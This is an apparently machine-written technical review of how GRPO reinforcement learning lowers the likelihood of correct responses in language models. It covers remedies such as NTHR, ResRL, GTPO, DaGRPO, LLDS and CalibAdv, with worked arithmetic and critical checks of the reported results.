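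The proof also assumes that every response in a group starts with a different token. Models often open their answers the same way, although Deng and colleagues call the assumption mild. In their example about primes, both the correct and the incorrect response begin "To determine". The assumption excludes such shared openings, where the conflict is most direct. With one correct and five incorrect responses, the hidden states along the shared sentence would also receive the net weight of −1.15, so the theorem understates the harm there.

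The score keeps two of the four terms in the full derivation. One omitted term concerns the first token and can have either sign. The other, which is never negative, is the upward push that a correct response gives its own hidden states. Without this term, a score of zero does not mark the boundary between gaining and losing probability. The score can rank responses by risk but cannot show on its own whether a particular response became less likely.

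GRPO also divides the update by the total number of tokens in the group, but the derivation omits this division. The omission only changes the scale of the update within one question. It could matter when comparing questions, because groups with longer responses have more pairs of tokens to add up.

### Testing the score

Deng and colleagues tested the score empirically because it relies on so many simplifications. For DeepSeek-1.5B, they took the first 100 AIME questions in their dataset, 57 of which had mixed groups. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they used 47 MATH questions with mixed groups. They ranked the questions by score and, separately, by measured Δ(x), then counted how many of the K questions with the highest scores were also among the K with the lowest Δ(x).

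| Model | K = 10, ranked by score | K = 10, random order | K = 15, ranked by score | K = 15, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 50% | 17.5% | 75% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 60% | 21.3% | 75% | 31.9% |

The figure of 75 per cent for K = 15 cannot be exact, because 75 per cent of 15 questions is 11.25. Eleven questions would be 73 per cent and twelve would be 80 per cent. The figures for random selection do fit K = 15, since 15/57 is 26.3 per cent and 15/47 is 31.9 per cent, so the error is probably in the rounding or in how the overlap was counted. The conference poster says only that the score beats random selection.

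*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* prints the same table, including the 75 per cent figure, but describes a slightly different score, averaged over the tokens of incorrect responses alone. Two different scores would be unlikely to give identical results, so the thesis is probably reprinting the table rather than reporting a second test.

The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. If the true count was eleven of fifteen, a random ranking would do as well less than once in 10,000 tries for either model. Even the weakest result, five of ten on 57 questions, would happen by chance only about once in 100 tries.

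It is less clear how much of the prediction comes from similarity. The score and Δ(x) are both sums over tokens, so both tend to have larger magnitudes for long responses. Deng and colleagues compared the score's ranking only with a random order. Ranking by response length or success rate would have been a harder test.

### Reducing the penalty on selected tokens

Because the score is a sum over tokens, it also shows which tokens of an incorrect response do the most harm. The thesis describes a token as harmful if its advantage times its gradient overlap with a correct response is negative. By this definition some tokens of correct responses are harmful too, but Ren advises against suppressing them, because they also raise the likelihood of their own response. Deng and colleagues likewise change only the penalties. (A later method, Token Hidden Reward, reweights tokens in both groups.)

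They call their method, and the token score it uses, negative token hidden reward (NTHR). For each group of responses, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Score each token of the incorrect responses by adding up ⟨e, e′⟩ × ⟨h, h′⟩ over all tokens of all the correct responses.
2. Score the tokens of the correct responses in the same way, and average the scores within each response. The threshold is the lowest of these averages times a constant β, normally 1.
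3. Where a token of an incorrect response scores above the threshold, multiply its advantage by η = 2 × |0.5 − p|.
4. Leave all other advantages unchanged and carry out the GRPO update.

When β is 1, a token in an incorrect response gets a reduced penalty only if it affects the correct responses more than a typical token of at least one correct response does. In the prime-number example, the tokens selected for a reduced penalty included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the three-graph example, the correct steps had high scores and the words of the mistaken step had low scores.

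The factor η is smallest when half the responses are correct, in which case the selected tokens get no penalty at all. With two correct responses of eight, η is 0.5, and the penalty on a selected token falls from 0.577 to 0.289. If the algorithm selects the shared sentence in all five incorrect responses, the net push on it becomes

1 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.289 = +0.29,

so the sentence now gains probability. Deng and colleagues chose this form of η to avoid relying too much on hard questions, where the few correct responses may be a poor guide to which tokens to protect.

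NTHR adds little computing time. GRPO already runs the model over each response to record the old probabilities, and the same pass supplies the hidden states NTHR needs. NTHR adds up the correct tokens' gradients once and compares each incorrect token with that total, instead of comparing every pair. It also ignores vocabulary that does not appear in the group's responses. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with MATH, NTHR took 22 of the 522 seconds in each training step, and its share was also around 4 per cent in the two other settings Deng and colleagues timed.

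A repeat of the one-step test checked whether NTHR reduces LLD, with η set to zero to remove the penalty from selected tokens. Δ(x) rose above its GRPO value across the questions tested, on all three models. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave only modest gains, so the choice of tokens mattered, not just the weaker total penalty. NTHR also avoided the reductions in Δ(x) that positive-only training had caused for some questions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

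This is good evidence that the NTHR score identifies the responsible tokens, but weaker evidence that the method improves training, because NTHR selects tokens by their estimated effect on the same quantity the test measures.

### Whether accuracy improves

Deng and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Most runs used the harder questions in MATH, and two used DeepScaleR, a harder set. The larger models trained for about 40 steps. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, followed by the difference between NTHR and GRPO. The last column leaves out the two smallest benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC.

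| Model and training set | Before | GRPO | NTHR | Difference, all five | Difference, three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
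| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 | +2.4 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.8 | 49.1 | 50.0 | +0.9 | −0.2 |

NTHR has a higher five-benchmark average than GRPO in every row, and it was ahead for most of training. But the average weights all five benchmarks equally, and AIME24 has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark and 0.67 on the average. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with MATH, NTHR solved one more AIME24 question than GRPO, which accounts for most of its 0.8-point gain in the average.

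The larger gain of 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B also came from a few questions on the smaller benchmarks. The AMC score rose from 35.0 to 47.5, a difference of five questions out of 40, and the AIME24 score rose by one question. On the larger OlympiadBench, the score fell from 29.9 to 26.8. Across the three larger benchmarks, NTHR did better than GRPO in three of the six runs and worse in the other three.

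The models answered each question once, always choosing the most likely token, and the tables have no error bars. The DeepSeek-1.5B results were so unstable that Deng and colleagues averaged the last two checkpoints. Any accuracy gain from NTHR is too small to distinguish from noise in these results, though NTHR does not appear to do much harm either.

Results for variations on the method are hard to interpret for the same reason. Applying η to all tokens of the incorrect responses, instead of selected ones, gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B an average of 40.00, below plain GRPO. The whole drop came from three AMC questions, so it is weak evidence that selecting tokens is essential. Setting η to 1 − p gave the best result on this model, 42.66, but the worst of the three versions on Qwen2.5-3B, 34.68. Deng and colleagues chose 2 × |0.5 − p| because it did well on both models, judging by the same benchmarks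 they used for the main results.

In the one-step test, positive-only training raised the likelihood of correct responses much more than GRPO on most questions. Yet after full training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it reached 39.84, against 41.14 for GRPO. If lazy likelihood were the main obstacle to learning, positive-only training should have produced the better model. One AIME24 question accounts for half of the difference, but most of the rest comes from OlympiadBench, where positive-only training scored 3.1 points lower. The comparison covers one model and one training run, so it cannot establish that penalties improve accuracy, but it is a reason not to treat a larger gain in the likelihood of sampled correct responses as a sign of better training.

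### ResRL: comparing hidden states alone

Negative Sample Reinforcement (NSR) gives incorrect responses more weight relative to correct ones, to keep training on correct responses from making a model's answers too uniform. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) argues that this makes LLD worse, because the heavier penalties also fall on steps that correct responses share. Its method keeps NSR's weighting, which reduces the advantage of correct responses to a tenth of its usual value, but lowers the penalty on tokens that resemble those in correct responses.

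ResRL measures resemblance by hidden states alone. For each prompt, it takes a sample of tokens from the correct responses, subtracts their average hidden state, and finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. It then subtracts the same average from the hidden state of each token in the incorrect responses, and measures how much of what remains lies outside those directions. This remainder, the residual, is

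R = ‖x − Px‖² / d

where x is the centred hidden state, Px is the part of it that lies along the 64 directions, and d is the number of coordinates. As a toy case, take two coordinates and suppose that the correct tokens vary only along the first. A token at (3, 1) has a residual of 1²/2 = 0.5, and a token at (1, 3) has a residual of 3²/2 = 4.5. ResRL would penalise the token at (3, 1) less, because it looks more like part of a correct response.

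This requires less computation per token than NTHR because it needs no prediction errors, but it adds a matrix decomposition for every prompt. Lin and colleagues prove that a larger residual lowers an upper limit on the similarity between a token's hidden state and those of correct responses. They take the similarity of the prediction errors as given.

ResRL leaves out the prediction errors, so it can reduce the penalty on a mistake that training should correct. A correct and an incorrect response have the same hidden state just before they first diverge, as in the "plus" and "minus" example. If the sampled directions capture that hidden state, the residual is small and ResRL reduces the penalty on "minus". NTHR would keep the full penalty, because the prediction errors point in opposite directions.

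Despite this, the reported results are good. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of three Qwen3 models on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers sampled per question.

| Model | GRPO | NSR | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The comparison with NSR is more informative because both methods reduce the weight of correct responses, but only ResRL adds the protection for similar tokens. This protection added between 1.1 and 4.9 points. Sampling 16 answers also makes these scores less dependent on a lucky answer than those for NTHR. On Qwen3-4B, the chance of solving a question at least once in 128 attempts was on average 7 per cent higher in relative terms than with NSR across three competition benchmarks. The model therefore did not gain accuracy by narrowing its range of answers.

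These experiments compare accuracy and do not test whether correct responses gained more likelihood, so only the theory supports the link to LLD. They also do not show whether ResRL improves on NTHR, because the mathematics comparison included only GRPO, NSR, DAPO and FlowRL as other methods. The scores cannot be compared with those of Deng and colleagues, who used older models and different training questions.

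## Format tags and other tokens shared by right and wrong answers

Developers often ask a model to mark its reasoning and its final answer with tags, so that a program can find the answer and check it. Wrong answers usually contain the same tags as right ones, so GRPO pushes the tags' probability up in some responses and down in others. Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO*, argue that the downward pushes can outweigh the upward ones, and the model then loses structure that every correct response needs.

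The reward has two parts. A response earns 10 points for format if it has all the tags, 1 if it has only some and 0 if it has none. It earns another 10 if the right answer is between the answer tags. With all the tags, a correct response therefore scores 20 and a wrong one scores 10. In a group of only these two kinds, the wrong responses score below the average, and GRPO penalises every token in them, including the tags that earned them 10 points. A response that closes its reasoning properly but omits the answer tags scores 1, and the penalty also applies to its correctly placed closing tag.

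### Finding conflict tokens by position

Simoni and colleagues define a conflict token as one that occurs at the same position in at least one response with a positive advantage and at least one with a negative advantage. They count positions both from the start and from the end because responses differ in length. In each direction, they keep only the first unbroken run of conflict tokens. They exclude isolated matches in the middle because the meaning of such a token depends on the text around it.

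Suppose a right response opens with the reasoning tag and "First add", and a wrong one opens with the same tag and "First multiply". The shared run from the start covers the tag and "First". The shared run from the end covers only the closing answer tag, because the answers differ. The tags that close the reasoning and open the answer fall between these runs, so the method usually leaves them unprotected, even though the paper gives the closing reasoning tag as an example of a token at risk.

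### Dropping penalties and doubling rewards

The method, Group-relative Trajectory-based Policy Optimization (GTPO), multiplies each token's advantage by a weight:

- 0 for a conflict token in a response with a negative advantage;
- 2 for a conflict token in a response with a positive advantage;
- 1 for every other token.

Simoni and colleagues chose 2 because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Doubling the positive ones makes up for the missing negative ones and keeps the total size of the signal the same, but it changes the direction. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, all eight have the same length, and all open with the same tag. The tag's advantages sum to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.577 = 0 under GRPO and to 2 × 2 × 1.73 = +6.93 under GTPO. GTPO thus trains the model to write the tag, whereas NTHR only reduces penalties. The extra push has little effect while the tag's probability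 is close to 1, because the gradient is then close to zero, but the effect grows if that probability falls.

### Entropy limits in place of the KL penalty

GRPO normally includes a penalty, with weight β, on the KL divergence between the model and a frozen copy of the starting model. Simoni and colleagues found that this penalty reacted too late. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the format reward began to drop around step 580 with β = 10⁻⁶ and around step 750 with β = 0.04. The KL divergence stayed flat until about step 1,200, but entropy started to climb as the format reward began to fall.

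They trace the rise in entropy to penalties on tokens the model chose confidently, the reverse of the squeezing effect. Each penalty slightly raises the probability of every alternative, including tokens that make no sense in that place, and these increases add up over many updates.

GTPO removes the KL term, which saves the memory and time needed to run the frozen copy, and controls entropy in two ways. Before training, it measures the model's average entropy per token on 100 training questions. If that average is below ln 2 (about 0.69, the entropy of an even choice between two tokens), GTPO discards every response whose average exceeds ln 2, whatever its advantage. It used this filter for Llama, which started below ln 2, but not for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which started above it. For both models, GTPO also subtracts 0.1 times each response's average entropy from the objective.

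### Results for GTPO

Simoni and colleagues trained both models on GSM8K and on MATH, with groups of 8 or 12 responses, and compared GTPO with supervised training and with GRPO at β = 0 and β = 10⁻⁶. On the corresponding test sets, GTPO scored up to 10 points higher than GRPO when the models had 32 attempts per question. The next table gives scores on two competition sets that the models had not trained on. Pass@1 is the percentage of questions solved in one attempt, and pass@64 is the percentage solved at least once in 64 attempts.

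| Model and training set | AMC pass@1, GRPO | AMC pass@1, GTPO | AMC pass@64, GRPO | AMC pass@64, GTPO | AIME 2024 pass@64, GRPO | AIME 2024 pass@64, GTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama, MATH | 20.0 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 7.5 | 37.5 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 30.0 | 40.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |

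The paper's headline gain of 75 points comes from the first row, where GRPO scored 5 per cent and plain supervised training scored 72.5 per cent, so that GRPO run had failed, even though Simoni and colleagues used its best checkpoint. In the other rows, the difference in AMC pass@64 runs from −2.5 to +17.5 points, on a test of 40 questions. The optimiser settings also differed, with GTPO averaging gradients over a far longer history than GRPO. GRPO on Llama collapsed with GTPO's settings, so using different settings was fair to GRPO, but the comparison doesn't show how GTPO would do with ordinary settings.

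In ablations with Llama on GSM8K, the conflict weights alone beat GRPO on accuracy and format for about 2,500 steps, then fell below it. Adding the entropy controls to plain GRPO prevented its early breakdown, and full GTPO did better still. The conflict weights therefore seem to help, but they don't prevent collapse. Either penalties on shared tags were not the main cause of the collapse, or penalties on the tags in the middle of the response, which the weights miss, were enough to cause it. Qwen did not collapse under GRPO.

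Cheng and colleagues list GTPO among the reports of lazy likelihood, but in their GTPO paper Simoni and colleagues tracked reward, entropy and KL divergence, not the log-likelihood of correct responses. Their format score estimates how often the current model writes all the tags, so when it falls, the tags have become less likely. The score cannot show that a rewarded response lost probability in the update that rewarded it, or that penalties on the tags caused the drop.

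*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) provides more direct evidence about penalties, using a number puzzle called Countdown. Training on the penalties alone greatly lowered the probability of the sampled tokens, especially the marker that ends a response, which usually follows the answer tags, so responses grew longer. Ordinary training with standardised advantages followed the same pattern, but training on the rewards alone did not.

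### DaGRPO: removing near ties

In *DaGRPO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that GTPO protects only the beginning and end of a response and misses conflicts deep in the reasoning. They attribute GRPO's instability to groups whose responses are too alike. On easy questions, correct and incorrect responses share most of their steps, so training pushes the probability of the same steps both up and down. On hard questions, there may be no correct response to learn from.

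They measure distinctiveness by difference in quality. GPT-4o compares each response with a verified solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and scores it from 1 to 10 based on its final answer and the validity and completeness of its reasoning. They keep a correct response in the update only if it scores at least 3 points more than the best incorrect one, and an incorrect response only if it scores at least 3 points less than the worst correct one.

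If two correct responses score 9 and 6, and three incorrect ones score 5, 2 and 2, the filter keeps only the 9 and both 2s. It would tend to drop correct answers with weak reasoning, along with nearly correct answers like those Deng and colleagues found on their worst-affected questions. But the scores do not measure overlap in wording, so two responses that are equally poor in quite different ways count as indistinct, while two that share every step but the last may count as distinct.

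DaGRPO also adds DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the groups, so that hard questions have at least one good response. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 500 steps. LUFFY, an earlier method, also mixes in solutions from a stronger model.

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.1 | 57.2 |
| DaGRPO, filter only | 45.9 | 59.9 |
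| LUFFY | 47.1 | 57.6 |
| DaGRPO, full | 48.8 | 59.0 |

The filter accounts for 1.8 of the 4.7 points gained in mathematics, and the borrowed solutions account for the rest. The filter itself depends on an outside model, GPT-4o, to grade every response during training.

Xie and colleagues did not measure the likelihood of correct responses either. Their evidence for conflicting gradients is that gradient norms spiked to around 10¹⁰ under GRPO and stayed smooth under DaGRPO. This is odd evidence, because opposing gradients partly cancel, which makes the total smaller. The entropy results are also hard to explain. Entropy fell below 0.05 in their GRPO run but rose in Simoni and colleagues' Llama runs as the model broke down, although both groups attribute these changes to much the same cause.

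### When opposing pushes fail to cancel

Contradictory pushes on a shared token do damage only when they are unbalanced, though both papers treat them as harmful in themselves. In the eight-response example above, every response opened with the same tag, and GRPO's pushes on the tag cancelled. Xie and colleagues write that near-zero updates force the model to unlearn or ignore valid patterns. A zero push can stop the model from learning a pattern, but it cannot make the model unlearn one.

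One possible source is length. As first published, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose four correct responses have 400 tokens each and four incorrect ones have 200, with advantages of +1 and −1. A shared opening tag then receives a net weight of 4/400 − 4/200 = −0.01. If the lengths are swapped, it receives +0.01. Simoni and colleagues warn of the first case but do not report which kind of response was longer in their runs. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect responses tended to be longer when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO, which would strengthen a shared tag. Many current versions of GRPO divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which removes this imbalance. Xie and colleagues did not divide by response length either, so the imbalance cannot explain their results.

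Even when all responses have the same length, if some lack a tag, the net push on that tag equals minus the sum of their advantages. A format reward normally puts such responses below average, so the push is positive. Under GTPO's reward, however, a right answer between answer tags but without the reasoning tags scores 11, one point more than a wrong answer in perfect format. In a group with one response of the first kind and seven of the second, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, and the net push on the opening reasoning tag is −2.65.

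Ordinary opening sentences don't earn a format reward, so training can make them less likely. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO in effect scores a shared opening by the average reward of the responses that begin with it. If three responses share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while three others earn 0.5 each, the opening's average is 0.33 and the group's is 0.42. GRPO therefore makes the opening less likely, even though the best response begins with it.

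One experiment tested the effect of shared tokens on GPT-2 small, which had to choose left or right four times. One path earned 1, every other path with the same first step earned −1, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. In all five runs, models trained with GRPO found the best path early but had abandoned it by the end. Dividing each token's weight by the number of responses that shared its opening raised the best path's share to 75 per cent. Lowering the first step's probability was reasonable at the start, when that step mostly led to bad outcomes, but GRPO lowered it so far that the model stopped trying the one good continuation.

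Tags later in a response follow different text in correct and incorrect responses, so the model's confidence in them also affects the updates. Suppose the model gives the closing reasoning tag a probability of 0.99 in a correct response and 0.90 in an incorrect one. If the two responses have equal and opposite advantages, the reward raises the tag's logit by 0.01 units and the penalty lowers it by 0.10. If the hidden states are similar, most of that penalty carries over to the correct response. Search agents have a related problem with an opening tag that all their responses share.

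Training software can also create an imbalance. Cheng and colleagues point out that it often splits a group across several updates, so a tag's penalties can arrive without the matching rewards. DaGRPO's filter has a similar side effect because it removes responses without recomputing the advantages of those that remain. In the group of five above, Xie and colleagues' settings give each correct response an advantage of +0.6 and each incorrect one −0.4. Before filtering, an opening shared by all five receives 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0. After filtering, one correct and two incorrect responses remain, so the opening receives 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2.

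## Search agents: falling likelihood and training collapse

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine while working out an answer. Developers who train search agents with GRPO often see the reward climb for a while and then drop to almost nothing, as the model begins to write nonsense. Deng and colleagues first found LLD in mathematics, where it mainly limited how much likelihood correct responses gained. In a later paper, they argue that it also causes these collapses in search agents.

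### How Search-R1 trains an agent

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method that most later work builds on. The prompt instructs the model to reason between a pair of tags and then write either a search query or a final answer, each in its own tags. When the model finishes a query, the software pauses generation, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds the three best-matching passages to the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches the action limit. If the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

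A trajectory therefore mixes the model's own text with text from the search engine. Jin and colleagues mask the returned passages from the loss, so the model reads them but isn't trained to produce them. In a PPO run on the 7B base model, masking raised the average exact-match score on seven question-answering datasets from 0.343 to 0.431. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model's answer is the same as a reference answer.

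Exact match also determines the reward, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A good query gets no reward of its own, and GRPO can penalise it if the final answer is wrong.

Jin and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, each as a base model and as an "instruct" model already trained to follow instructions. GRPO learned faster because PPO's critic needs time before its estimates are useful. But GRPO's reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO's stayed stable. Before collapsing, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO on three of the four models.

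### Three phases of a GRPO run

Deng and colleagues followed the likelihood of correct trajectories through a GRPO run on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. They describe three phases:

- At first the reward rises, but the likelihood of correct trajectories hardly changes.
- From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood falls slowly. The reward continues to rise, and the size of the gradients stays steady.
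- After step 120, the likelihood drops sharply and the reward starts to fall. The gradients then explode, and training collapses.

Entropy rose slowly at first and then very fast in both the 3B base and instruct models. Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed, so longer trajectories cannot explain the falling likelihood.

Such curves could fall because the model writes different trajectories later in training. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the one-step test at several points in the run, using the 3B instruct model and the first 50 training questions. Decreases in likelihood became more common as training went on. Between steps 120 and 140, the correct trajectories became less likely on more than half of the questions. The sample is small, at most 50 questions, but these are actual decreases, not just small gains.

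### Good searches in failed trajectories

The first reason Deng and colleagues give for search agents suffering more than models that solve mathematics problems is that correct and wrong trajectories share searches. They count the first search of a wrong trajectory as correct if it returned the same documents as a correct trajectory's search. The proportion of such searches rose steeply during training and reached about 60 per cent by step 140.

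One pair of trajectories answered a question about who won Australia's 2015 rugby league final. Both made almost the same query and received largely the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned the reward. The other answered "North Queensland", and GRPO penalised its search along with its answer.

The likelihood of the model's first action also fell faster than that of its second. The first action was initially more likely, because it comes before any unfamiliar retrieved text, but around step 110 it became less likely than the second.

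When correct and wrong trajectories share a good search, the penalties on the wrong ones weaken the upward push on that search's likelihood, but sharing alone can't reverse it. If all the correct trajectories and 60 per cent of the wrong ones open with the same search, the net push is still upward, by the same arithmetic as for the shared sentence in mathematics. The likelihood can fall only if the penalties have more effect per token than the rewards.

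Deng and colleagues argue that penalising wrong trajectories can make correct ones less likely, because wrong trajectories have a lower probability under the model. A low-probability token has a large prediction error, so penalising it strongly affects similar tokens elsewhere. Retrieved passages differ from what the model would write itself, and its confidence in its next action falls with each round of searching. After step 80 of training, wrong trajectories were consistently less likely than correct ones. The theorem behind this argument applies the similarity score from the mathematics work to each action in turn and inherits that score's assumptions.

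Suppose the model gives a query word a probability of 0.9 in a correct trajectory and 0.5 in a wrong one, and a single alternative word has the remaining probability in each case. The prediction errors are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.5, −0.5). If the hidden states are alike and the advantages are +1 and −1, the word in the correct trajectory gains 0.02 from its own reward and loses 0.10 from the penalty on the wrong one, a net change of −0.08. If the two probabilities then drop to 0.8 and 0.4, the gain becomes 0.08 and the loss 0.24, so the net change doubles to −0.16.

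Deng and colleagues call this loop the "LLD death spiral". Lower likelihood produces larger prediction errors, which strengthen the penalties and lower the likelihood further. Their formal definition requires the average likelihood of correct trajectories to fall by more at each step while correct and wrong trajectories stay similar, but it doesn't prove that GRPO must enter the spiral. In the example, the loop also depends on the word staying less likely in the wrong trajectory than in the correct one. If both probabilities reached 0.5, the reward and the penalty would cancel.

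Deng and colleagues describe a second case that fits the theory less well. Asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model wrote a long string of almost random words before it searched and gave a wrong answer. They argue that so many improbable tokens produce large penalties that dominate the update. But penalising an improbable word mainly raises the probability of the word the model prefers there, as the squeezing example showed. A word's low probability makes penalising it more harmful to a correct trajectory when that trajectory contains the same word, as in the rugby query. Penalties on gibberish, which a correct trajectory is unlikely to contain, should do less direct harm.

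### The LLDS penalty

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS (short for LLD suppression), adds a penalty to the GRPO loss when protected text becomes less likely. For each token, let

δ = ln π_old(token) − ln π(token)

where π_old is the model that sampled the trajectory and π is the current model. A positive δ means that the token has lost likelihood. The penalty is

L_LLDS = (1/N) × Σ over actions { Σ max(0, δ) if the action's total δ is above zero, otherwise 0 }

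where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in the protected trajectories. The full loss is L_GRPO + λ L_LLDS, with λ normally set to 0.2.

Suppose an action has four tokens whose log-likelihoods change by −0.05, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.01. The total change is −0.06, so the LLDS penalty applies, but it counts only the two decreases, which sum to 0.09. If the second token's log-likelihood had risen by 0.12 instead, the total change would have been +0.04 and the penalty would not apply.

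The condition on the action's total is called gating. Deng and colleagues also tried a version without gating, which penalises every token that lost likelihood, and a version that gates by whole response. For the 3B base model trained on Natural Questions alone, the published average score with plain GRPO was 0.303. The average was 0.321 without gating, 0.323 with response-level gating and 0.332 with action-level gating. These last three scores differ only slightly, but action-level gating also beat response-level gating in three comparisons on a larger training set.

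Like DPO-Positive, LLDS acts only after likelihood has fallen. On the first update after sampling, π and π_old are the same model, so every δ is zero and the penalty has no effect. It therefore can't prevent the decrease that the one-step test measures. The penalty acts in later updates on the same batch, and if training goes over the batch only once, the decreases it corrects come from updates on other trajectories.

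LLDS protects trajectories with an advantage of zero or more. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages in that group are zero, so LLDS protects those failed trajectories too.

A variant called LLDS-MA, for "masking answer", reduces the penalty on tokens in the final answer until the model averages two valid searches per question. Deng and colleagues introduced it because the 3B base model made only one search per question, even with LLDS. The penalty on answer tokens is multiplied by a factor equal to half the average number of valid searches per question, up to a maximum of 1.

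### Scores and baselines

Deng and colleagues trained on Natural Questions combined with HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. The table gives average exact match on the seven datasets.

| Qwen2.5 model | PPO, from Search-R1 | GRPO, from Search-R1 | LLDS | LLDS-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.441 | not run |
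| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.480 | not run |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.483 | not run |

Deng and colleagues report a 45.2 per cent improvement for the 3B base model, but a rise from 0.312 to 0.440 is 41 per cent. Most of that rise came from answer masking, which protects part of the rewarded text less. Masking also increased the model's searches per question from one to more than two. The average score rose from 0.240 to 0.372 on datasets that need several facts, but barely changed on simpler questions.

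The PPO and GRPO columns show scores that Jin and colleagues published. Deng and colleagues used these scores because their own GRPO runs all collapsed within 300 steps. They describe the published GRPO scores as coming from the best checkpoint before collapse, which would favor GRPO. However, the scores with and without LLDS come from different groups' training runs.

Scores in this setting vary a good deal between research groups. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, could not fully reproduce the Search-R1 results. They reached 0.403 with PPO on Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 0.431 for the base model. Xu, Lu and colleagues also ran GRPO with a shorter prompt that does not ask the model to reason before it acts. This run scored 0.433 without any likelihood penalty, which is 0.083 above the GRPO baseline for the 7B base model in the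 table.

Two further comparisons do not rely on Search-R1's figures. Adding LLDS to GSPO, a method related to GRPO that applies the importance ratio to whole responses, raised the 3B instruct model's score from 0.331 to 0.451. On the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO scored 0.212 because the model never learned to search. LLDS raised this to 0.374, and LLDS-MA to 0.427. It is therefore hard to attribute the gains to weak published baselines alone.

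Deng and colleagues also varied λ, the strength of the penalty on falling likelihood, on the 3B instruct model. Training collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with λ at 0.01. With λ at 0.2, it was still stable at step 500, where the plotted curve ends. Training stayed stable for longer with a stronger penalty, which is some of the best evidence that the penalty itself stabilises training.

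### CalibAdv and the dominance of penalties

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, attribute the collapse to negative advantages, which outweighed positive ones for almost all of training in their GRPO runs. They argue that this imbalance repeatedly pushes the model away from well-formed text that happened to end in a wrong answer, with too little reward to keep its output coherent.

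The advantages in a group sum to zero over trajectories, but not necessarily over tokens. If wrong trajectories are longer, more tokens are penalized than rewarded, which is presumably part of why the likelihood falls.

Like Deng and colleagues, they found many good searches among the penalised steps. They call a document "silver" if a correct trajectory for the same question retrieved it, and judge a search likely correct if all the documents it returned are silver. On Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97 per cent of the penalised search steps met this test, and the share was higher in early rounds.

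A search can retrieve the same document as a correct trajectory without being useful. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that the 2018 Wikipedia copy lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents for three multi-step question sets, including the two that Wu and colleagues trained on. The copy lacked evidence needed for 3,321 of 9,000 sampled training questions. A model trained by the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory in many cases. The documents it retrieved in those correct attempts would count as silver even if they had not helped.

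To check their measure, Wu and colleagues had members of their own team judge a sample of 100 steps whose documents were all silver, and the judges found 89 per cent helpful. A language model rated 83 per cent of such steps helpful, against 17 per cent of steps with no silver documents. The measure is thus informative but noisy, and 43.97 per cent is best read as a rough estimate.

Their method, CalibAdv, makes three corrections. The first reduces the penalty on a search step by multiplying its negative advantage by 1 − c, where c is the share of the step's documents that are silver. If two of three documents are silver, an advantage of −0.6 becomes −0.2. To stop the model from escaping penalties by repeating a good search, CalibAdv sets c to zero when the step's reasoning or documents overlap too much with those of an earlier step.

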